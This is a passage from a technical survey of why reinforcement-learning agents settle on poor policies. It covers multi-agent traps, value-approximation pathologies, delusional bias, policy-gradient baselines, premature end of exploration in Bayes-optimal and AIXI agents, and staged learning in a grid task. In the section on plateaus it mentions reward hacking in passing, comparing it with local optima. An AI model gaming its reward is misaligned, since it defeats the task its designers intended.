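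However, joint choice is not always enough to escape an inferior policy. DeWeese and Qu describe two agents that each hold the number 0 or 1 and see only their own. Matching on 0 gives a reward of 3 per step and matching on 1 gives 10, but an agent loses 5 whenever it changes its number. With γ = 0.9, always choosing 0 has an expected return of 24.2 and always choosing 1 has 95.8. Even a gradient that accounts for both agents changing at once stays at always choosing 0 for k = 1 and k = 2, because the penalty for changing outweighs one or two steps of better matching, but it escapes at k = 3.

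Hidden information can also stop learning at a policy where no single agent is doing its best. In a second example from *Finite-Sample Convergence in Networked Average Reward MARL*, one agent chooses between two actions without seeing its neighbour's state. When it chooses each action half the time, the gradient is exactly zero, because shifting towards either action helps in one hidden state and does equal harm in another. The expected reward there is 2/3, while choosing one action a quarter of the time would give 10/13. Learning often starts from an even policy, but it can escape this point more easily than (*b*, *b*), because the even policy has the lowest expected reward on the curve and any noise in the gradient would move the policy away from it.

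The same paper proves that a strong enough entropy bonus makes the regularised objective concave in the action probabilities, so it has a single peak. In the two-agent example, a bonus weight of 0.75 is enough. Each agent then settles on choosing *a* about 91% of the time, for an expected reward of about 1.66, which is below the optimal 2 but above the 1 they get in the trap. The required weight depends on the problem, and the paper calls the bonus a remedy rather than a universal fix.

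### Estimates that undermine themselves

The algorithms discussed so far followed the true gradient of an objective and stopped at a poor local optimum. Value-based methods can do worse because they choose actions by comparing value estimates, and with function approximation the estimate for one state depends partly on data from other states.

Sarsa, a relative of Q-learning, moves its estimate Q(s,a) towards r + γQ(s′,a′), where a′ is the action the learner actually takes next. If it stores its values in a table and explores suitably, it converges to the optimal values. In *Understanding the Pathologies of Approximate Policy Evaluation when Combined with Greedification*, Young and Sutton (2020) credit Gordon with observing in 1996 that Sarsa with approximation and ε-greedy exploration can switch between policies forever. Gordon later showed that the weights stay in a bounded region, but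 this result gives little information about how good the policies in that region are.

Young and Sutton use three small problems to show how bad they can be. In each, the learner starts at A and goes either left, through B and D, or right, through C and E. The total reward is 0 on the left path and 2 on the right. The approximator cannot distinguish B from E, or C from D, so each pair shares one estimate. The algorithm fits the estimates to the states its current policy visits, then switches to whichever direction looks better from A.

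| Left path pays | Right path pays | Estimates while going left (left, right) | Estimates while going right (left, right) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1, then 1 | −1, then 3 | 0, 1 | 3, 2 | Switches forever |
| 1, then −1 | 3, then −1 | 0, −1 | −1, 2 | Keeps its first direction |
| 1, then −1 | −1, then 3 | 0, −1 | 3, 2 | Always ends up going left |

In the first problem, a learner that goes left finds the correct values of B and D, which are 0 and 1. Because C shares its estimate with D, going right now looks worth 1, so the learner switches. It then finds that C is worth 2 and E is worth 3. B shares E's estimate of 3, so left looks better again. In the third problem, shared estimates always make left look better. The learner ends at the worse policy from any start, even though the class contains the better policy and can represent its values exactly on the states that policy visits.

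These results do not depend on the algorithm being simple. Young and Sutton ran Q-learning and two actor-critic methods, which train a policy using estimates from a separate value function, 30 times each on every problem. In the first problem, Q-learning oscillated, while the actor-critic methods settled on a random mixture of left and right. In the third problem, all three methods consistently converged to the inferior policy. REINFORCE, which uses observed returns instead of value estimates, can still get stuck at a local optimum. But it avoids these particular failures because it can stay at the best policy in the class if it reaches it.

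### Delusional bias

Q-learning has a related problem. Its target uses the highest estimate at the next state, which is based on the assumption that the learner will be able to choose that action there. Lu, Schuurmans and Boutilier (2018), in *Non-delusional Q-learning and Value Iteration*, point out that this may be false in a restricted class, because a chain of updates can rely on one action in one state and another action in the next when no single policy in the class takes both. They call the resulting error delusional bias.

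Their example has four states in a row, no discounting, and two actions, "stop" and "go on". Stopping in the first state earns 0.3 and usually ends the episode, but with probability 0.1 it moves the learner to the fourth state. Stopping anywhere else ends the episode with nothing. Going on leads to the next state, and going on from the fourth earns 2 and ends the episode. The approximator has two weights, u and v:

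| State | Estimate for stopping | Estimate for going on |
|---|---|---|
| First | v | 0.8u |
| Second | 0 | 0.8u |
| Third | 0 | −u |
| Fourth | v | −u |

The best policy goes on in every state and earns 2. The approximator cannot express it, because going on requires a positive u in the second state and a negative u in the third. The best policy it can express stops in the first state and goes on in the fourth if it gets there, for an expected return of 0.3 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.5. Weights of u = −2 and v = 0.5 produce this policy.

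When half its actions are random, Q-learning converges instead to about u = −0.235 and v = 0.279. In the fourth state, stopping then has a slightly higher estimated value than going on (0.279 against 0.235), so the learned policy stops there, misses the reward of 2, and earns 0.3. Of the total loss of 1.7, 1.5 comes from the restricted policy class and 0.2 from the algorithm.

The reward in the fourth state pushes u down towards −2. This raises the estimate for going on in the third state, which becomes the target for going on in the second. To fit that target, the update pushes u back up, which lowers the third-state estimate that the target came from. The updates settle on a compromise that is wrong in the fourth state too. Lu and colleagues find that the learner reaches the best policy in the class if it leaves out the inconsistent updates, so poor approximation alone cannot explain the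 failure.

Their algorithm stores several candidate values for each action, along with the set of weights that would justify each value. When it combines values from successive states, it discards any combination whose values have no weights in common. They prove that it finds the best policy in the class when the model is known and the set of states is finite. It runs in polynomial time for linear approximators, but tracking all these sets is impractical for a deep network. Su, Ooi and colleagues (2020), in *ConQUR*, therefore replace exact tracking with a penalty on inconsistent targets across training batches and a search over several networks at once.

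Approximation can also make the estimates grow without limit. Suppose the approximator values one state at w and a second at 2w, and the first leads to the second with no reward. With γ = 0.9, the target for the first state is 1.8w. Each update with a step size of 0.1 multiplies w by 1.08, so 100 updates at this state multiply it by about 2,200, even if there are no rewards anywhere. If the second state simply ends the episode, an update there would multiply w by 0.6, so regular visits to both states would prevent the growth. Divergence becomes a risk when the learner updates some states much more often than its policy would visit them. Lu and colleagues construct a different example of divergence, where correcting for delusional bias restores convergence, so some instability that seems to come from approximation may come from inconsistent choices.

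In the "discounting paradox", a policy trained with γ = 1 earns less undiscounted return than one trained with γ = 0. A shorter horizon can help simply because it passes on fewer inconsistent values.

### The missing discount factor

Discounting causes a different problem in policy gradient methods. The true gradient of the discounted return multiplies the update at step t by γᵗ. At γ = 0.99, this factor shrinks the update at step 500 to less than 1% of its size. Most implementations leave the factor out, though they still discount later rewards when estimating the value of an action.

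Nota and Thomas (2019) prove in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?* that the policy gradient update without the discount factor γᵗ, where t is the time step, need not be the gradient of any function. In their example, an agent makes two decisions in a row and earns a reward of 1 only if it chooses the first action both times. Let σ₁ and σ₂ be the probabilities of choosing that action at each step, each with its own parameter, and let σ₁′ and σ₂′ be their derivatives. The update is γσ₁′σ₂ for the first parameter and σ₁σ₂′ for the second. If these were the partial derivatives of a smooth function, differentiating the first by the second parameter would give the same result as differentiating the second by the first. The results are γσ₁′σ₂′ and σ₁′σ₂′, which differ whenever γ is below 1.

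In this example the discrepancy does no harm, because both parts of the update still favour the right choices. It is also harmless whenever each state has its own parameters, because leaving out γᵗ changes the size of a state's update but not its direction. When states share a parameter, however, the changed sizes can reverse the direction of the total update.

Nota and Thomas construct such a case with one parameter, the probability p of choosing action *a* over action *b* in every state. In the first state, *a* earns 1 and *b* loses 1. In the second, *a* loses 2 and *b* earns 2, but *a* then leads to a reward of 100 and *b* to a loss of 100. With γ = 0, only the first reward counts towards the discounted return, so *a* is better. It is also better without discounting, with a total of 99 against −99. The update, however, adds the immediate effects in both states with equal weight:

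2p(1 − p) − 4p(1 − p) = −2p(1 − p).

This is negative for every p strictly between 0 and 1. Even with exact updates, the policy moves towards always choosing *b*, which is the worst policy by either measure. The parameter falls without limit, so the policy approaches this worst case but never reaches it.

A γ of 0 is extreme, and in this example any value above 0.01 corrects the direction. Nota and Thomas say that similar examples exist for γ of 0.99 or higher when the consequences are delayed long enough. Their result applies to the plain update, computed from the current policy's own episodes. It does not automatically extend to algorithms such as PPO, which changes the objective at each round, or SAC, which learns from stored data and adds an entropy term. They examined eight popular algorithms, including PPO and SAC, and found that all eight omit the factor and only one of the accompanying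 papers points this out.

They also acknowledge that such methods work well in practice and that nobody has fully explained why. One plausible view, taken in *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods* (2022), is that the update is a biased approximation to the gradient of the undiscounted return. Designers often care about that return, and the bias disappears as γ approaches 1.

### From two states to large networks

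All these problems are hand-made, and none of the papers measures how often similar failures occur in ordinary training. How far the results carry over depends partly on whether the learner fails only from certain starting points. The two-state trap catches only policies that begin with θ below 0.325, and the two-agent trap catches only those that begin with too low a probability of action *a*. A network that starts by choosing all actions with equal probability would avoid both. The third problem of Young and Sutton and the shared-parameter example of Nota and Thomas are more worrying because the learner goes wrong from every starting point.

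The network's capacity also affects which policy is learned. Young and Sutton tested their problems again using deep Q-learning with small networks. Each state had its own range of inputs, so the network was free to distinguish them. With four hidden units, the learner reached good performance on all three problems, although slowly on the third. With two hidden units, 23 of 30 runs on the third problem converged to the inferior policy and the other 7 oscillated. On the second problem, even the smaller network eventually found the better policy in every run, so the simplified analysis was too pessimistic for that problem.

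This finding is compatible with the claim of Lu and colleagues that more expressive approximators do not resolve delusional bias. Any network of fixed size has some set of choices it cannot combine, so it will fail on some problem, but a large enough network can represent every choice that a given small problem requires. In practice, the outcome depends on the size of the network relative to the task. Young and Sutton note that an Atari game takes up 2 to 4 kilobytes, while the agents that play it can use over 4,000 kilobytes of parameters. They expect this relation to reverse as agents face more complicated worlds, and they add that training never fits the values perfectly, even when the network is large enough to do so.

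Limited observations can also force a policy to treat different states alike. If a robot's camera shows the same image in two places, a policy that receives only the current image must act the same way in both. The two-state problem could describe such a robot. A larger network would not help it, although a memory of earlier images might.

*Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* (Mei and Osband, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that a theoretical failure need not appear in practice. Mei and Osband prove that a modified policy gradient, which gives little weight to rare actions with bad results, finds the best policy when the logits are separate. They also construct an exact counterexample with shared parameters, in which the method can settle on a suboptimal policy. Yet when they trained a neural network to label handwritten digits, the method recovered from bad starting points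 faster than the standard gradient. They conclude that the counterexample marks "a boundary of the theory rather than a practical prohibition".

That experiment supports their conclusion only for single decisions, because each episode ended after one choice of label. It could not reveal the trap in the two-state problem, where the learner gets more reward only if it changes several actions in a row. When a learner does poorly on a task with a long chain of decisions, the network may be too small, or the algorithm may have missed a policy the network could already express. Enlarging the network is a reasonable first test, but if the result does not improve, the original network may have been large enough.

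## Exploration that stops too early

A network large enough to express the best policy can still miss it if the learner stops trying the actions that policy needs. In reinforcement learning, the learner sees rewards only for the actions it takes. In on-policy methods the current policy chooses those actions, so a bad update also changes the data for the next update, which doesn't happen when a model learns from a fixed set of labelled examples. *Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas et al., 2020) calls this a vicious cycle and shows that the learner can end up choosing a bad action forever.

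### A two-armed bandit

In the simplest example, a good arm always gives a reward of 1 and a bad arm always gives 0. The policy has one parameter, θ, and pulls the good arm with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), so raising θ improves the policy. The learner uses the natural policy gradient, which finds the best arm quickly with exact gradients, but here it has to estimate each update from a single pull.

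Before each update, the learner subtracts a constant b, called a baseline, from the reward. With step size α, the two possible updates are

good arm: θ ← θ + α(1 − b)/p

bad arm: θ ← θ + αb/(1 − p).

The policy picks the good arm with probability p and the bad arm with probability 1 − p, so the average change in θ is α(1 − b) + αb = α. The baseline b does not affect this average. Practitioners normally use one to make the updates less noisy.

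However, the baseline does change the effect of each single pull. With b = −1, a pull of the bad arm lowers θ by α/(1 − p). The arm's reward of 0 is higher than the baseline, so the update makes the arm more likely. Chung and colleagues call this committal behaviour, meaning that whatever action the learner has just sampled becomes more likely, good or bad.

Suppose that θ starts at −1 and α is 0.5. If the learner keeps pulling the bad arm, the numbers develop as follows.

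| Bad pulls so far | θ | Chance that the next pull is bad | Chance of an unbroken run of bad pulls, including the next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.00 | 0.731 | 0.731 |
| 1 | −1.68 | 0.843 | 0.617 |
| 2 | −2.28 | 0.907 | 0.559 |
| 3 | −2.83 | 0.944 | 0.528 |
| 5 | −3.88 | 0.980 | 0.500 |
| 10 | −6.40 | 0.998 | 0.486 |

The last column levels off at about 0.484 instead of falling to zero, because each bad pull soon cuts the chance of a good one by almost 40%, and chances that shrink this fast add up to a small total. The learner therefore has a 48% chance of never pulling the good arm.

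For any negative b and any starting value θ₀ of zero or less, Chung and colleagues prove that the chance of pulling the bad arm forever is at least

(1 − e^(θ₀)) · (1 − e^(θ₀ + αb))^(−1/(αb)).

In the example, the bound is (1 − e^(−1)) · (1 − e^(−1.5))², or about 0.38. It is below the true value partly because the proof uses a decrease in θ of only 0.5 for each bad pull, while the first bad pull lowers θ by 0.68.

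A run that pulls the good arm first can still end on the bad arm. The first good pull raises θ to 2.7 and the good arm's probability to 0.94, but a single bad pull after that would lower θ by about 8. Including runs that reverse in this way, about 51% of runs end on the bad arm.

Half the runs fail even though the average update always points the right way. A good pull raises θ by 1/p, which is about 600 after ten bad pulls. The average stays positive because these jumps get larger as they happen in fewer and fewer runs.

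Chung and colleagues also simulated this bandit with a baseline of −1 at three step sizes, with 100 runs of 200 pulls each. The share of runs that ended on the bad arm rose from 5% at the smallest step size to 14% at the middle one and 22% at the largest. Larger steps also made the policy settle sooner, so a user who chose the step size by how quickly the policy settled would pick the one that fails most often.

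### When less noise is worse

Noise does not explain these failures, as a bandit with three arms and rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0 shows. The lowest-variance baseline does guarantee success in the two-armed bandit, where it is b = 1 − p and makes both updates exactly α.

With a softmax policy, pulling arm a adds α(r(a) − b)/π(a) to that arm's logit. The minimum-variance baseline b averages the three rewards, weighting each by 1/π(a), so the rarest arms count most. It is 0.57 when all arms are equally likely, and 0.50 when the second-best arm has a probability of 0.98 and the others 0.01 each. Both are below the second-best arm's reward of 0.7, so pulling that arm makes it more likely. Chung and colleagues prove that even when all arms start equally likely, the policy has a positive chance of choosing the second-best arm forever.

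A baseline of 0.85 gives a higher variance but prevents this failure. Pulling the best arm raises its logit, and pulling either of the other arms lowers that arm's logit. Every pull therefore makes the best arm more likely, and the policy converges to it with probability one. The same holds for any baseline between the two highest rewards.

In their experiment, the policy started with probabilities of about 0.006, 0.12 and 0.88 for the arms with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0. They compared the minimum-variance baseline with one 0.5 higher and one 0.5 lower, which have equal variance, and ran each 15 times. Some runs with the minimum-variance baseline and some with the lower one ended on the second-best arm, but none with the higher one did. When the policy started with equal probabilities, the minimum-variance baseline did well, so the failure they proved possible from that start seems to be rare.

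A similar pattern appeared in a grid of four rooms. The two rooms next to the start held goals with rewards of 0.6 and 0.3, and the farthest room held a goal with a reward of 1. With the baseline shifted down by 1, the natural policy gradient got stuck on a policy that reached no goal in time. Higher baselines led to higher returns, although the agent did not fully converge to the best policy. With the ordinary policy gradient, shifting the baseline up or down made little difference here, so the effect depends on the update rule as well as the baseline.

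### The committal rate

*Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (Mei, Dai and colleagues, 2021) gives a way to calculate how quickly an algorithm commits to an action. The committal rate on an action a is defined for a learner that samples a at every step. It is the largest exponent k for which 1 − π(a), the probability of choosing any other action, shrinks at least as fast as 1/tᵏ after t steps. The rate is zero if that probability never shrinks towards zero, and infinite if it shrinks exponentially.

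An algorithm can be certain to find the best action only if its committal rate on every suboptimal action is at most 1. The chance of sampling an action forever is the product of its probabilities at each step. If the chance of doing something else at step t is 1/(t + 1), a committal rate of 1, the product over T steps is 1/(T + 1). This goes to zero, so the learner is sure to try something else eventually. If the chance is 1/(t + 1)², a committal rate of 2, the product falls towards one half, so the learner has a 50% chance of never trying anything else.

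The ordinary softmax policy gradient has a committal rate of exactly 1, because its update for a sampled action shrinks in proportion to 1 − π(a). The natural policy gradient divides by π(a) instead. With positive rewards and no baseline, every sample raises the sampled action's logit by at least a fixed amount, so the committal rate is infinite.

A rate of 1 makes escape certain, but it can still be slow. In the two-armed bandit with b = −1, the ordinary policy gradient lowers θ by αp at each bad pull, so after t bad pulls in a row, p is close to 1/(αt) for large t. The chance of seeing only bad pulls for T steps falls roughly in proportion to T^(−1/α). With α = 0.5, it falls as 1/T², but with α = 10, running a thousand times longer only about halves it.

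| Update rule | Rate on the best action | Rate on suboptimal actions | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural policy gradient, no baseline | Infinite | Infinite | May settle on a bad action |
| Ordinary softmax policy gradient | 1 | 1 | Finds the best action |
| Natural policy gradient, baseline between the two highest rewards | Infinite | 0 | Finds the best action exponentially fast |
| Natural policy gradient, baseline above every reward | 0 | 0 | Wanders forever |
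| No update | 0 | 0 | Stays where it started |

The last two rows show that a low committal rate is not enough. A baseline above every reward makes each sampled action less likely, so the policy never settles on any action.

Mei and colleagues also prove that some on-policy algorithms face a trade-off between speed and certainty. Such an algorithm can be certain to converge to the best action, or it can have some chance of converging to a single action faster than 1/t, but not both. The proof assumes that no sequence of samples raises the best action's probability more than sampling that action every time, and that the algorithm commits to at least one suboptimal action at the same rate as to the best one. Converging to the best action faster than 1/t requires a committal rate above 1 on that action. The algorithm then has the same rate on a suboptimal action, so it has a positive chance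 of getting stuck there.

The baseline between the two highest rewards avoids the trade-off because it makes the algorithm commit only to the best action. But choosing such a baseline requires knowing roughly what rewards the two best actions give, which is most of what the algorithm is meant to learn. Mei and colleagues leave open whether an on-policy algorithm could avoid the trade-off without such help. They also assume that the algorithm receives each reward without noise, which they call a significant limitation. However, this assumption also means that these failures can occur without misleading rewards.

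Mei and colleagues use the trade-off to explain why the same algorithm often gives very different results with different random seeds. They consider some failed runs unavoidable because TRPO and PPO, two widely used algorithms, build on the natural policy gradient. This is plausible, but the theorem does not prove it, because both algorithms also limit how far the policy can move in one round of updates, and the researchers leave the effect of such techniques as an open question.

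Running several independent copies and keeping the best one reduces the risk. In the two-armed example, where 51% of runs fail, ten copies would all fail only about once in 800 attempts. Mei and colleagues prove that the number of copies needed grows only logarithmically with the inverse of the acceptable failure rate. But the method depends on each copy having a reasonable chance of success, and on a hard task almost every copy may fail in the same way.

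### Value baselines, forced sampling and entropy bonuses

A common baseline is J, the expected reward of the current policy. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) proves that with this value baseline, the natural policy gradient converges to the best action with probability one, at a rate of 1/t. As the policy settles on an action, J approaches that action's reward, so the difference between them shrinks and so does the update. In the three-armed bandit with probabilities of 0.01, 0.98 and 0.01, J is 0.696. The second-best arm's reward is only 0.004 above this baseline, compared with 0.199 above the minimum-variance baseline. The value baseline works by making the updates less aggressive, even though their variance is still unbounded.

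The proof assumes more than a learner usually has. It uses the exact value of J, and when rewards are noisy, its step size depends on the true average reward of the sampled action. For problems with many states, it also requires a start distribution that covers all of them. In deep reinforcement learning, a second network usually estimates the value, and an estimate that is too low can make the learner committal again. If that network initially predicts zero and every return is positive, whichever action the learner tries looks better than expected and becomes more likely.

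Another remedy is to let a separate policy choose the actions, so that actions still get tried after the learned policy stops favouring them. The update is then divided by the chosen action's probability under this sampling policy, a correction called importance sampling that keeps the average update right. Chung and colleagues prove that in a bandit with a single best arm, the learned policy then converges to that arm for any bounded baseline, provided that t · εₜ² grows without limit, where εₜ is the lowest probability the sampling policy gives any arm at step t. A constant εₜ of 5% satisfies this condition and so does t^(−1/4), but 1/t does not.

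The drawback is that the learner has to keep pulling arms it has good reason to think are bad. The result also covers only bandits, where one pull shows what an action leads to. If the best policy needs ten unusual actions in a row and the learner picks each with probability 0.05, it will complete the sequence about once in ten trillion attempts. Chung and colleagues also acknowledge that importance sampling has a reputation for making learning unstable in problems with many states.

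An entropy bonus rewards the policy for staying random. In the two-armed bandit, a bonus with weight τ adds −ατθ to each natural gradient update, which pushes θ back towards zero. With baseline b = −1 and τ = 0.1, this push cancels the effect of a bad pull once θ has fallen to about −10. The policy can no longer settle permanently on the bad arm, but at θ = −10 it chooses the good arm only about once in 22,000 pulls. With τ = 0.5, θ stops falling at about −2.2, where roughly one pull in ten is good. The larger bonus shortens the wait for a good pull, but the best policy under that bonus chooses the good arm only 88% of the time.

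In *The Cliff of Overcommitment with Policy Gradient Step Sizes*, Jordan, Neumann and colleagues (2024) studied the loss of entropy in a small navigation task. The agent moves around a square, losing 0.01 reward per time step, and starts nearer to a goal worth 1 than to a goal worth 10. They trained policies with REINFORCE at 800 randomly chosen step sizes. Below the best step size, learning was slow but usually succeeded. Just above it, training times rose steeply and more runs failed.

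Larger steps made entropy fall faster, and every run that went a long time without success had low entropy. Some successful runs also lost entropy quickly, apparently because they were already heading for the better goal. Both successful and failed runs had updates that overshot and lowered the return, so Jordan and colleagues attribute the failures more to lost exploration than to overshooting. This does not explain all their results, since neural-network policies with continuous actions often failed even at small step sizes. PPO, which they ran with entropy bonus weights of 0, 0.001 and 0.01, showed the same cliff.

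### When an ideal agent stops exploring

These failures all involve fairly crude update rules, but even an agent that reasons perfectly about its own uncertainty can miss the best policy. A Bayes-optimal agent starts with a prior, which gives a probability to each environment it might be in. It updates these probabilities as it learns and always follows the plan with the highest expected return under them. That plan includes exploration only when the expected gain from the information exceeds the return lost by exploring, so the agent can rationally stop exploring before it finds the best policy.

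*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives an example with two actions. The safe action always gives a reward of 0.5. The risky action gives 0 before some unknown step i and 1 from then on. The agent assigns probability 1/2 to the risky action always giving 0, and 1/(2(i + 1)(i + 2)) to each possible i, starting from 0. Its discount factor is 0.9, and values are scaled so that a reward of 1 forever has a value of 1.

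At step 0, the risky action has a 1/4 chance of paying. Trying it once and returning to the safe action if it fails is worth 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for always playing safe. So the agent should explore at first. But if it tries the risky action at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that this action never pays rises to 102/103. Another attempt at any later time is then worth at most

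(102/103) × 0.45 + 1/103 ≈ 0.455,

which is less than 0.5. The agent never tries again.

Cohen and colleagues chose step 100 for convenience. One failed attempt at step 9 or later is enough to make the agent give up, because the chance that the risky action will ever yield a reward is then at most 1/12, and another attempt is worthwhile only if that chance is at least 1/11. If the action starts yielding a reward at step 1,000, the agent will have given up long before and will receive 0.5 forever instead of 1. Its reasoning is still correct, because given what it knew, the expected loss from another attempt was greater than the expected gain.

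The best-known agent of this kind is AIXI, defined by Marcus Hutter. Its prior gives some weight to every computable environment, and more weight to those that a shorter program can describe. No real computer could run AIXI, but researchers use it as a theoretical model of a very intelligent agent. According to *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015), Laurent Orseau showed that AIXI does not approach optimal behaviour in every computable environment. It learns to predict the results of the actions it takes, but generally not the results of those it avoids.

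Leike and Hutter show that the choice of prior can make this much worse. For any computable policy π, however poor, they construct a "dogmatic" prior that puts most of its weight on an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows π, but gives zero reward forever after a single deviation. The remaining weight goes to an ordinary mixture of all computable environments. While the agent follows π, both parts predict exactly the same observations and rewards, so the agent's experience never changes their relative weights, and the agent never learns that the punishment isn't real.

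Suppose the prior gives the threat ten times the weight of the ordinary mixture. The agent then believes there is about a 0.91 probability that deviating from π leads to zero reward forever. Since rewards are between 0 and 1, it expects at most about 0.09 from deviating. If it expects to earn 0.2 by following π, it will follow π, even if another policy would earn 1. It deviates only if the reward it expects from π falls below about 0.09.

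Although this prior is artificial, it gives positive weight to every computable environment, including the true one, so having the truth among its hypotheses does not protect the agent. In sequence prediction, changing the universal programming language behind the prior adds only a limited number of errors. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI has no similar guarantee, because an agent may keep a false belief about an action for as long as it avoids that action, whereas a predictor's errors can show up whatever it does. They add that an extra exploration component can reduce the problem.

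### Environments without traps

The dogmatic prior deters exploration by giving weight to environments where exploring brings a permanent penalty. In an ergodic environment, a suitable policy can take the agent from any state to any other with probability one, so the agent can recover from every mistake. A prior restricted to ergodic environments would therefore give no weight to a permanent penalty.

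Ergodicity lets an agent recover from exploratory mistakes, but a Bayes-optimal agent may still choose not to explore. Suppose one arm always gives a reward of 0.5, and another gives either 1 every time or 0 every time. The agent assigns a probability of 0.05 to the second arm always giving 1. Trying that arm once loses at most one step's reward. With γ = 0.9, the normalised expected return from trying it is 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.4775, which is less than the 0.5 from staying with the first arm, so the agent never tries it. With γ = 0.99, the return from trying it is about 0.52, so the agent does explore.

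In this example, a patient enough agent will try the second arm however unlikely it considers the good possibility, because one lost step matters less the further ahead the agent looks. Patience does not help against the dogmatic threat, which threatens the agent's whole future, however long that is. Ergodic environments are therefore an exception for agents that are patient enough, or that explore by rule as ε-greedy Q-learning does. Leike and Hutter caution that, without further assumptions about AIXI's prior, we cannot say it succeeds in every ergodic Markov decision process.

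### The price of a guarantee

If a Bayes-optimal agent may stop exploring too early, designers could instead require an agent that is certain to explore enough. Lattimore and Hutter defined such a requirement, called strong asymptotic optimality. In every computable environment, the value of the agent's policy must, with probability one, approach the best value available from its current position. Some agents meet this requirement under suitable discounting, and others meet a weaker version in which the shortfall only has to approach zero when averaged over time. Cohen and colleagues prove that such guarantees are dangerous in a world with traps.

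They prove that, for any event, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will, with probability one, either cause the event or lose the ability to cause it. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or, in their terms, incapacitated. An event is accessible if a recognisable kind of situation keeps recurring in which some fixed, computable course of action would bring the event about within a set number of steps, with at least some fixed probability. The agent has lost the ability to cause an event when the event is no longer accessible in this sense.

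To prove this, suppose the agent tries a course of action in a recurring situation exactly n times and never again. There is a computable environment that matches the true one until attempt n + 1, after which it gives the maximum reward forever. The agent never makes that attempt, so it has the same experience in both environments and behaves the same way. In the second environment, it repeatedly passes up the maximum reward, which contradicts the guarantee. The agent must therefore try every such course of action infinitely often, including those that might destroy it. If each attempt carries a 1% risk of destruction, the chance of surviving 500 attempts is less than 1%.

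This argument requires that rewards have a known maximum, that the environment does not restart after a disaster, and that the guarantee covers every computable environment. The true environment must also satisfy what Cohen and colleagues call the No Heaven Assumption: no sequence of actions leads to rewards that stay close to the maximum forever. Otherwise, an agent could reach such rewards and safely stop exploring. For the weaker guarantee, they prove a similar result about situations that recur with a positive long-run frequency.

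The requirement to cover every computable environment is the easiest one to reject. An engineer who is confident that the thousandth fall down a staircase will be no better than the first can exclude the possibility that it will be better from the agent's hypotheses. The agent then doesn't need to test it, but its guarantee no longer holds if the engineer is wrong. Cohen and colleagues reply that an advanced agent in the real world will face an environment too complex for the usual simplifying assumptions. One of them recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tested this, which an asymptotically optimal agent would have had to do.

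The word "incapacitated" also covers some harmless cases. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that a chess program cannot destroy itself by any move it makes, yet nobody would call it incapacitated. They argue that a capable agent in the real world would have to lose a huge amount of its general ability to lose every means of self-destruction. The proof does not establish this empirical claim. The theorem also gives no timescale, so it does not show whether a particular agent would meet disaster within its working life.

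Strong asymptotic optimality is less demanding than it sounds, because it compares the agent only with the best it can still do. If the delivery robot explores a stairwell, falls and can never move again, every policy available to it earns no reward, so anything it does from then on is optimal. Its regret measured from the beginning is still large, and if its reward was accurate, so is the gap between its behaviour and the intended task.

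Cohen and colleagues propose a different kind of agent, called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor. It is more likely to hand over control when it expects to learn more from the mentor's actions. They prove that Mentee hands over control less and less often and eventually performs at least as well as the mentor. Mentee is not guaranteed to find the best policy, and its exploration is only as safe as its mentor.

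## Plateaus: how deep networks settle on simple, suboptimal policies

Deep networks can also lock in a poor policy early and then build on it. HalfCheetah is a simulated two-legged robot that can only run forwards or backwards and is rewarded for its speed. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet* (Irpan, 2018) describes a training run in which it learned to move along on its back. Irpan guesses that the robot first discovered, through random movements, that falling forward earned more than standing still. Once it fell forward every time, it would have discovered that one strong push turned the fall into a backflip, which earned a bit more. After that it always landed on its back, and shuffling forward from there was probably easier to learn than getting up and running.

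Irpan considers poor local optima like this one much more common than reward hacking. That is a practitioner's impression, and his account of the cheetah is a reconstruction of a single run, so neither shows whether networks get stuck at arbitrary poor policies or tend towards particular ones. More recent experiments suggest that networks often reach simple policies first and can stay at them for a long time.

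### From the corner to the cheese

Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, trained networks to move a mouse to a piece of cheese on an 11×11 grid. The mouse starts in a random cell and moves up, down, left or right. It earns 1 for reaching the cheese, discounted by γ for each step after the first. The cheese is in the top-left corner with probability 1 − α, and is placed uniformly at random on the grid with probability α. The network has roughly 200,000 weights and learns by plain REINFORCE without a baseline, using 9,600 episodes per update.

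The networks typically learned three policies in sequence. The drifting policy moves up or left with equal probability, wherever the mouse and the cheese are. It usually ends up in the corner, but wastes half its moves once it reaches a wall. The corner policy takes a shortest path to the corner and passes through the cheese if the cheese lies on such a path. The cheese policy goes straight to the cheese. Regret stayed almost flat during each stage and fell quickly between stages.

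The table compares the three policies at α = 0.6 and γ = 0.98. The returns and regrets follow from the rules of the game, assuming each policy behaves exactly as described. The complexities are estimates averaged over 25 trained networks.

| Policy | Return, cheese in the corner | Return, cheese anywhere | Regret at α = 0.6 | Mean complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drifting | 0.77 | 0.07 | 0.51 | 28 |
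| Corner | 0.84 | 0.26 | 0.37 | 126 |
| Cheese | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0 | 329 |

Elliott and colleagues trained 14 or 15 networks with different random seeds at each of 12 settings of α (0.4 to 0.7) and γ (0.97 to 0.99). At every setting, the networks learned the drifting policy early in training. How long they kept it depended mostly on γ. According to a formula fitted to the results, at α = 0.6 the networks moved to the corner policy after about 740 updates for γ = 0.97 and 990 for γ = 0.98. With γ = 0.99 and α at 0.6 or 0.7, they skipped the corner policy and switched directly from drifting to going to the cheese. A higher γ makes short paths less important, so wasting moves against a wall lowers the return less.

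### What the complexity number measures

The complexity in the table is the local learning coefficient, λ. It comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models in which many different parameter settings behave alike. Roughly, λ measures how precisely the weights must keep their current values to maintain the network's performance.

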